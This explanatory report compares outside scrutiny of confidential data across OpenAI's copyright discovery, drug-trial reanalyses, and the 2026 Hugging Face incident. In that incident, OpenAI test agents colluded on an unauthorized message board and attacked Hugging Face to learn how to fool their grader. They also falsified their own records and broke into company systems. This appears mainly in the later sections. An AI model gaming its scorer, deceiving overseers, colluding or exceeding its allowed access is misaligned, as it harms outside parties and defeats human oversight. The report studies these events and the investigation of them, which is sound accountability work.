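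Wang refused to reconsider on December 2, and OpenAI took the dispute to District Judge Sidney Stein. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld her orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order protected them enough. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI.

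The users had no representative of their own in this dispute. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had a commercial reason to keep the conversations from the publishers. The television programmers in *CBS v. FCC* were somewhat better off, since they could object to the disclosure of their own contracts.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence and for misleading them about its ability to search its data (Los Angeles Times (2026), *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the publishers of invading users' privacy. In August it urged the judge to reject the penalties, which could include barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

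By then OpenAI was using the sample in its own defense. In a brief filed on October 23, it reported that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). OpenAI could not have calculated that rate from the small selection it had wanted to hand over. The rate doesn't settle whether ChatGPT's paraphrases replace the original articles. On November 2, 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win part of the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

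### Could lawsuits open safety evaluations?

Families have sued OpenAI and other chatbot companies, alleging that the chatbots encouraged their relatives to harm themselves. A company's internal safety evaluations would be obvious evidence in such a case, because a jury deciding whether the company was careless would want to know what its tests found before release and how its managers responded. The company would probably ask for a protective order, since the tests may describe ways around its safeguards.

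Outsiders may not know when a plaintiff has obtained such an evaluation. Documents produced in discovery go to the other side's lawyers and usually enter the court's files only when someone uses them in a motion or at trial. If the case settles first, the lawyers may have to return or destroy the documents.

The copyright litigation shows one way confidential documents can partly reach the public. In 2026 the *Times* filed a brief that quoted internal messages from OpenAI and Microsoft, its business partner and co-defendant. A Microsoft director had described AI companies' collection of people's work as "the largest theft of labor in human history", and the head of ChatGPT had called the product an existential threat to publishers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* reports that the documents themselves remained sealed or redacted at the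 companies' request.

An opponent had chosen these quotations, and readers couldn't check the context. This would be a bigger problem with safety tests. If a brief reported that a model had failed 30 of 100 tests on self-harm, the public would need to know how hard the tests were and whether the company fixed the model before releasing it.

Discovery still gives plaintiffs a power that evaluators under contract lack. OpenAI could not stop cooperating when the publishers insisted on the full sample, and a judge with no stake in the outcome ruled on its privacy argument. In New Jersey, the court rejected a $1 million penalty that an expert negotiating alone with Cybergenetics might have had to accept.

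But discovery is available only to people who have a legal claim or face criminal charges, and it is slow and expensive. The *Times* sued in late 2023 and won the final ruling on the conversations two years later. By July 2026 it had spent more than $28 million on litigation with AI companies. A safety problem in a new model could affect millions of people before a lawsuit exposed it.

An expert who discovered such a problem would also need the judge's permission to warn the public. In Johnson's case, getting that permission took a news organization, a free legal team and a city that did not object. An AI company with a product on the market would be more likely than the city to fight the request.

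## Drug trial data reanalyzed by outside researchers

Johnson's experts had the DNA program's code but could not tell the public what was wrong with it. Researchers who reanalyze drug trials are usually free to publish, but drug companies have often refused them the data. Two teams eventually got much of the data they wanted, one for the flu drug Tamiflu and one for the antidepressant paroxetine, and both reached less favorable conclusions than the published articles had.

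### What regulators see

A drug trial produces records at several levels of detail. Staff fill in a case report form for each patient, recording symptoms, doses, test results and anything that went wrong. The company enters this patient-level data into a database and translates the doctors' descriptions of side effects into standard terms so that it can count them. It then writes a clinical study report for regulators, which includes the plan for the trial (the protocol) and can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article about the same trial might be ten pages long.

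Each step can lose information. Suppose a doctor writes that a teenager swallowed a bottle of pills after an argument, and the company codes this as "emotional lability", a term for mood swings. Someone who reads only the article won't learn about the overdose.

Regulators don't always have complete trial data either. According to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lacked full study reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

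### The long wait for the Tamiflu reports

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu in the 2000s in case of a flu pandemic, and the United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on it before the 2009 outbreak. Health agencies expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of the hospital. These expectations came mostly from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche. It reported that the drug cut chest complications that needed antibiotics from 10.3 to 4.6 percent of patients, and hospital admissions from 1.7 to 0.7 percent. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals.

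The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew about the same trials and disagreed. It made Roche state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and cited the company for claiming otherwise. Other American health agencies kept repeating the claim.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the Kaiser article in its review. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that nobody could check most of the trials behind the article. The Cochrane team asked Roche for the data. Roche offered a confidentiality agreement that would have covered all the data and barred the reviewers from disclosing that the agreement existed. The reviewers refused to sign because they could hardly publish a review without saying where the numbers came from.

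In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to release full study reports within days. It supplied about 3,200 pages, and the team did not realize at first that these were only parts of the reports. Doshi and colleagues recount that over the next year and a half, Roche justified holding back the rest by citing patients' privacy, questioning the reviewers' objectivity and complaining that they copied journalists on their emails. In April 2011 it told them they had "all the detail you need" and that assessing drugs was a job for regulators.

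That last reply resembles the necessity test in *CBS v. FCC*, except that here the company itself judged whether outsiders needed its data. The reviewers already knew that their material lacked the trial protocols and the full history of changes to them.

The outside researchers got tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency in 2011 through a freedom of information request. In early 2013 GSK, which makes Relenza, a flu drug similar to Roche's Tamiflu, sent them five discs of study reports, and Roche had sent six more by September. Neither company attached conditions. The discs held more than 160,000 pages.

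### What the reports changed

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues reviewed the reports in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014). The review covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants and 26 Relenza trials with 14,628, according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*.

Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, close to earlier claims, but the reviewers found no reduction in adults' hospital admissions. In a companion article, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), they reported that the drug prevented pneumonia in about one adult in 100. But no study report described an X-ray or laboratory test to confirm the pneumonia, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

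The drug also caused nausea in about one adult in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22. The study reports had already revealed serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles did not report any.

Roche called the review's methods unclear and often inappropriate, and warned that its conclusions could damage public health. The main scientific dispute was over which patients to count. The Cochrane team counted everyone who took the drug for a flu-like illness, since doctors often prescribe it without knowing whether the patient has flu. Roche preferred to count only patients with confirmed infections.

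Roche's choice to count only patients with confirmed flu could make the comparison unfair, though it seems sensible because a flu drug can't help someone with a different virus. The trials confirmed many infections by looking for a rise in antibodies, and the study reports showed fewer such rises in patients on Tamiflu than on placebo. If the drug suppresses antibodies, the count leaves out some treated patients who had flu. Readers of the journal articles would have had trouble spotting this problem.

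In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, with funding from Roche, published an analysis of patient-level data in *The Lancet*. Among adults with confirmed flu, they found that 4.9 percent of those on Tamiflu had chest complications needing antibiotics, compared with 8.7 percent of those on placebo, and that the Tamiflu group had fewer hospital admissions. Among all participants, including those without confirmed flu, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 17.8 hours, close to the Cochrane estimate of 16.8. The two teams largely agreed on what the data contained but disagreed about how to use them. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled more trials and found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, even among outpatients with confirmed flu.

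None of these trials provides much evidence about the sickest patients. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2016 review, recommended Tamiflu for people hospitalized with flu because observational studies consistently found fewer deaths among severely ill patients who took it. Those studies are weaker evidence than randomized trials, since the patients who got the drug may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Still, governments could reasonably keep some of their stockpiles for severely ill patients without accepting the claims in the Kaiser article.

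### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression in a trial called Study 329. They took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo for eight weeks. Keller and colleagues reported in a 2001 journal article that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

An FDA reviewer disagreed the following year and called it a failed trial because neither drug had clearly beaten the placebo. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that doctors still wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for American children and adolescents that year. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article.

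The next year, an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials asked GSK whether it would correct the article. GSK replied that the article reflected the authors' honest views and was not misleading. The initiative encourages outsiders to publish a corrected account when a company won't, and Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues did so in *Restoring Study 329* (2015).

The outside researchers first looked at whether paroxetine worked. The protocol's two main measures of success were the fall in a depression score that runs from 0 to 52 and the share of patients who improved by a set amount. The score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. That gap of 1.6 points was not statistically significant, and it was below the 4 points that the protocol had required for a real difference to patients. The share who improved by the set amount was 67 percent on paroxetine and 55 percent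 on placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference either.

The team's results matched those in the company's own study report. The 2001 article had reached a different conclusion by relying on four measures that were not in the protocol. The company said it had added them before it learned which patients took which drug. The team repeatedly asked for documents from that time to confirm this but never received them.

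Each added measure is another chance of a false positive. The study report included tests of 28 measures. If a drug did nothing and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76 percent. Measures of depression tend to be correlated, so the real chance was lower, but still well above 5 percent.

The larger changes concerned harm.

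| | 2001 article | Company's study report | Reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior | | | |
| Paroxetine (93 patients) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Imipramine (95) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Placebo (87) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events | | | |
| Paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Imipramine | 340 | 493 | 552 |
| Placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

The team counted suicidal or self-injurious behavior in 12 percent of the paroxetine group and 2 percent of the placebo group. The article and the study report had mostly described such events as emotional lability. The team also included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug, which accounts for some of the increase.

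The article left out adverse events that affected fewer than 5 percent of patients. This can hide a common problem if the company spreads it over several terms. If 4 percent of patients are "agitated", 4 percent "anxious" and 4 percent "nervous", none of these appears in the table. The article also put psychiatric events in the same category as headaches and dizziness. Because headaches and dizziness were common in every group, this made the drug look more like the placebo.

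The totals in the table make the change look larger than it is, because the team found more events in the placebo group too. Per patient, the article reported 1.2 times as many adverse events on paroxetine as on placebo, and the reanalysis found about 1.4 times as many.

### Reading through a "periscope"

GSK had put the study report and most of its appendices on its public website, but not the case report forms. It agreed to show the team all 275 forms, about 77,000 pages with identifying details removed, though only through a remote desktop that the team called the periscope. The system worked like a merger data room that the team could use from home.

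Readers could see one page at a time and could not print, annotate or sort the forms. One person had to do nearly all the reading, with a colleague helping on ambiguous cases. Le Noury and colleagues checked 93 forms, or 34 percent, in about a thousand hours. At that rate, the remaining 182 would have taken nearly 2,000 more hours. The forms they read were also missing at least 1,000 pages.

The researchers chose the forms of 85 patients who had left the trial early and eight others who had become suicidal. This was a good way to find problems quickly, but the error rate in forms chosen this way may not apply to the rest.

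GSK had a legitimate reason to control access. Only 35 boys took paroxetine across 12 centers, or about three per center. Someone who knew a boy's age and the date of his overdose could probably recognize him without a name. Doshi and colleagues argue that redaction can deal with this risk, and that secrecy betrays patients who joined a trial to contribute to medical knowledge. Redaction works well for protocols and summary tables, but a detailed account of one teenager's illness is harder to redact. A secure portal makes sense for those records, though GSK could have made it much less awkward to use. For example, it could have let two approved readers mark up the same form without exposing the form to anyone new.

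GSK also approved the team's analysis plan before the work began. Such approval could let a company block an analysis it disliked, but it also stops outsiders from trying method after method until they get a damaging result. GSK did not stop the team from publishing, and the team posted its detailed data tables and the study reports online for others to check.

### Reanalysts make choices too

Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that doubts about the original article had brought some of them together. David Healy had testified as an expert for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyze GSK documents for a class action over Study 329. The team tried to limit bias by following the company's protocol and by coding side effects without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

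The outside researchers still had to make judgments. They counted dizziness as a cardiovascular problem, for example, though another team might have counted it as neurological. That choice helps explain why the cardiovascular events on paroxetine rose from 7 in the study report to 44 in the reanalysis. They also compared all three groups at once before comparing any two, as the protocol required, but conceded that some statisticians would compare paroxetine with placebo directly. They published those comparisons in an appendix.

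A project at Yale tested how much such choices matter. Medtronic, a medical device company, supplied its trial data on a protein that surgeons use to help bones in the spine fuse. Yale gave the data to two independent research centers with the same instructions. One center combined all the types of surgery to get a larger sample, and the other analyzed each type separately because the risks differed. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* describes both approaches as defensible and the findings as largely similar. This is a reason to give data to more than one team, because findings that two outside groups agree on are harder to dismiss as biased.

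### How often reanalysis changes the conclusion

*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found only 37 reanalyses of patient-level trial data in a search of the medical literature. Thirteen (35 percent) reached a different conclusion from the original analysis about which patients to treat. Nine of the 13 concluded that more patients should get the treatment.

Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent teams. The others shared at least one author with the original trial, so most of this evidence comes from researchers revisiting their own work. Researchers are also more likely to reanalyze a trial that someone disputes, and journals may prefer to publish a reanalysis that finds something new. The share for ordinary trials is therefore probably well below 35 percent.

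*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* randomly sampled 62 studies from 292 main studies of medicines that the European Union approved from 2017 to 2019. The researchers requested patient-level data for all 62 and received it for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. Their reanalyses confirmed the main conclusions of all ten.

That is reassuring, but ten trials is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all trials had faulty conclusions, ten chosen at random would all be sound about 6 percent of the time. Companies may also be slower to share data from trials they are less sure of. The 52 trials without data may be as reliable as the ten, but outsiders cannot check.

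### Who asks for the data

Researchers can now request data from many trials through online platforms. They usually submit a proposal and sign a data use agreement, and often have to work inside a secure system. Vivli (2026), one of the largest platforms, listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors on October 1, 2026. It had received 2,233 requests, of which it had approved 1,054 and denied 281, and researchers had withdrawn 865. The data had led to 646 publications.

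Withdrawals outnumbered denials three to one, so delays and paperwork may stop more projects than refusals do. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) platform offers data from more than 500 trials. An undated Yale School of Public Health guide, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, counts 215 publications from 166 projects.

Many of these publications do not check the original trial. One paper listed in Vivli's *2026 publications* (2026) is about whether a history of bleeding predicts heart trouble in people with an irregular heartbeat. This research is useful, but it wouldn't reveal whether a company had miscounted side effects. Many shared datasets get few or no requests, and *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, published in March 2026, points out that academics are still rewarded for the number of publications they produce. A scientist who spends a year confirming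 someone else's result may therefore gain little professionally.

### How much of the data outsiders needed

Both reanalyses relied mainly on study reports. The Cochrane team reached its conclusions about Tamiflu without a full patient-level database. For Study 329, the public study report was enough to show that paroxetine had not beaten the placebo, and the reanalysis also took its count of 11 suicidal patients from that report.

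The case report forms added less information than their volume suggests. The study report's listings omitted 23 adverse events that the team found in the paroxetine group's forms, 14 percent of the events recorded there. But the listings also omitted 13 percent of the placebo group's events, so the omissions did little to favor the drug. Most of the distortion came from how the company and the article's authors had named and grouped the events.

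The forms mattered more for explaining why patients had quit the trial. For the main eight-week phase, the study report listed one paroxetine withdrawal as due to an overdose and none as due to suicidality. After reading the forms, Le Noury and colleagues still attributed one to the overdose, but they attributed five others to suicidality. They concluded that checking harms requires the forms. That is fair, since without them nobody could have known whether the study report's listings were roughly complete. But a sample of the forms may be enough to check this, if outside researchers choose it.

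The regulator's own opinion would also have helped a great deal. FDA staff had doubted both Tamiflu's effect on complications and paroxetine's benefit in adolescents years before the outside teams published. British regulators told doctors in 2003 not to prescribe paroxetine to depressed patients under 18, and the FDA ordered a prominent warning about suicidality on antidepressants in 2004. The 2015 reanalysis came after these warnings and mainly gave doctors a detailed public account of how the article had gone wrong.

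The journal still has not retracted the article. It attached an expression of concern in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued its owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 while the journal's review was still under way (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). Murgatroyd has since sued again, this time to make the publisher, Elsevier, warn customers before they pay for the article (Demasi, *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*).

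## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

The paroxetine reanalysis came out 14 years after the article it corrected. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study one of its failures, the Hugging Face incident, while its staff were still investigating it, and the researchers published a 91-page report within a month. They could search far more material than GSK's access system allowed, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report.

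In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out computer tasks without step-by-step human direction, and intended them to work separately and offline. But about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20, according to its technical report, and announced this the next day.

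### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a proposal on July 28 for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

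Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause. If a stage of training had rewarded this kind of behavior, for example, the company's planned fix would need to address that.

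To answer these questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In an even more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changed. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

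### What OpenAI agreed to

A day later, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow investigation. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the terms.

| | METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
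| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 percent of the agents, but not the internal model that powered the rest |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from one week |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data | Out of scope |
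| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The agreement listed seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym exercises had contributed to the behavior.

The investigation's scope left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training and could be corrected. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

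OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators could not verify the June date, and almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from July 7 or later. Agents had already been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

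The investigators had no access to the internal model, which was a serious limit because they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research. It told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped attack another company, but OpenAI could perhaps have run a few tests for the investigators on an isolated machine.

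METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR was well funded and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence.

### How three visits changed the evidence

OpenAI had planned a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. The investigators worked on the premises, as in a merger data room, and OpenAI sent them their own draft and supporting material the next morning. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 additional transcripts, then a much fuller copy of the board late on the last day.

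The investigators' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were. OpenAI invited them back. Before the second visit, they described the broader datasets they would need, but offered to continue with the data they had if they could clearly state its limits. OpenAI chose to have them continue with the existing data, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble.

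On the second visit, August 5 and 6, the investigators measured how much data they were missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the investigators had records of only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

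OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts for a third visit, on August 15 and 16. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that used the board, not by judging which transcripts seemed important. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to a specific action by an agent in the new set and believed that agents in the set had written six others. If they were right about all 99, the set was probably close to complete. If the set had included the agents behind only 90 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have produced at least 99 matches about once in 3,000 tries.

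Other outsiders could use the same method whenever a firm has two separate records of the same events. If the Cochrane reviewers had had a list of all the documents in each Tamiflu report, from a regulator for example, they would have seen immediately that Roche had held some back.

The additional data changed the findings and made them more certain. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. They also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts. All the falsifications they found were obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

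The outside investigators could not read most of the fuller dataset themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Using AI agents for the analysis was fast but unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed. A model from another developer, running on OpenAI's machines, might have been a useful check.

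The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior. They did not have time to study much of the resulting analysis for three of those behaviors, including attempts to evade security checks.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. This was a big improvement on the secret agreement that Roche offered the Cochrane team. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.

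The two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers what kind of information was missing. If OpenAI removed something important and they could not agree on how to describe it, a redaction summary statement at the top of the report would say so. The published statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

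Such a statement may give investigators some bargaining power, since a company would probably rather describe a gap than have an unexplained one disclosed on the first page. It is also more informative than the black bars in NorthWestern's letters, because someone who has read the hidden text judges whether it matters. But readers have to trust that judgment, because no judge or regulator read the full version and ruled on the redactions.

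OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the report could quote. The investigators included more than 100 excerpts in their private version for OpenAI but could include only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out one excerpt because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, and gave only a tentative description.

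Some redactions make claims hard to check. The investigators calculated that technical resets had erased records covering about 7.5 percent of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They thought this overstated the lost activity, which they put at 3 to 4 percent, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. Most of the record is intact under either figure, so this redaction does little harm. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, which could matter more to anyone trying to explain the incident.

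OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they acknowledged that METR relies on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

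The investigators were honest to admit this, but it shows a weakness that the redaction statement can't fix. Readers can see that OpenAI removed a number, but they can't see that the investigators chose a milder sentence. American trade lawyers get their access from a government agency, so they have to protect a rival's secrets but have no reason to go easy on the rival. METR does have a reason to go easy, because its next invitation has to come from a company it might criticize.

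### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, at the same time as the outside report. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI had used their findings in its own work, so it is hard to say exactly who discovered what.

The outside investigators' clearest contribution was explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to get the solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. But the agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

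This matters for preventing another attack. Hiding answers better could stop agents from stealing them, but it would not help with agents that already have the answers and want to mislead whoever grades them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but acknowledged that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answer.

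The outside report gave a better sense of how many agents went along with the attack. Of 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, even though agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. OpenAI's post quoted a few agents that refused to take part.

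OpenAI's report covered a longer period, from May to July 19, and included the attack on the company's own systems. In it, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert also noticed the board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but no outsider had permission to look for other missed warnings.

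Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues did describe the instructions, which told each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

The public has only OpenAI's account of the role of training. The company found that unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It suspected that the behavior had spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also reported that the tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The investigators could not test these important claims.

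The investigators could answer the question OpenAI had added about the exercises. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs in ExploitGym were impossible to break into in the specified way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it concerns a test that other people had designed. The investigators could not examine the possible cause in OpenAI's own training.

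### Was the investigation independent?

Critics mostly objected to OpenAI's control over the terms. The Indian Express complained that OpenAI had dictated them and limited the inquiry to a single week. The inquiry's official period was 18 days, but the evidence was limited to about a week.

Senator Richard Blumenthal took up the complaint in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had refused the investigators any information and why it had given them data for such a limited period. He also wrote that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and asked whether METR and Redwood had received data about these posts.

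Wijk and colleagues had warned that agents also communicated outside the main message board, but thought these channels carried only a small share of the messages relevant to the attack. They may well be right about the week they studied. The German posts, which went on for weeks, suggest the problem was larger than an investigation of one attack could show.

The end date also weakened the evidence from the week itself. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough control of the system behind it to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those final days.

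METR and Redwood called the investigation an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought them in early, given them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and made staff available during a crisis. It also kept supplying data after they criticized what they had received. A company that only wanted a favorable report could have stopped after the first visit and published a draft full of caveats.

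The critics are most persuasive about the choice of questions. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions from the evidence, and they corrected OpenAI's early account of the agents' motive. But the redaction statement covers only what OpenAI removed from their report, so readers can't learn from it what the investigators would have found in the training data or in the days after July 13. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but it does very little to show whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

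Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, said in comments quoted by Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

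In November OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR and three other groups. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could still choose which staff some of the assessors spoke to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the objection is similar to the one about the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine.

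## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. By mid-October, two months after the investigators' last visit, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk researchers. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see far more than the outsiders who tested the two companies' models in 2023, but they still need the companies' invitation to work there.

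### From private tests to unredacted reports

METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and in early 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later explained that this work wasn't an audit, though some people had taken it for one. Its NDAs gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the models' release. OpenAI also did not let the team train GPT-4 further on particular tasks or test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

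OpenAI's terms were still strict three years later. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published summary. But by then METR could read the model's raw reasoning, and it disclosed OpenAI's approval at the top of the summary.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public would not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and discusses the redactions in the public version.

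METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of a model automating AI research (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had read five passages omitted from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and took the planned changes into account in the updated review.

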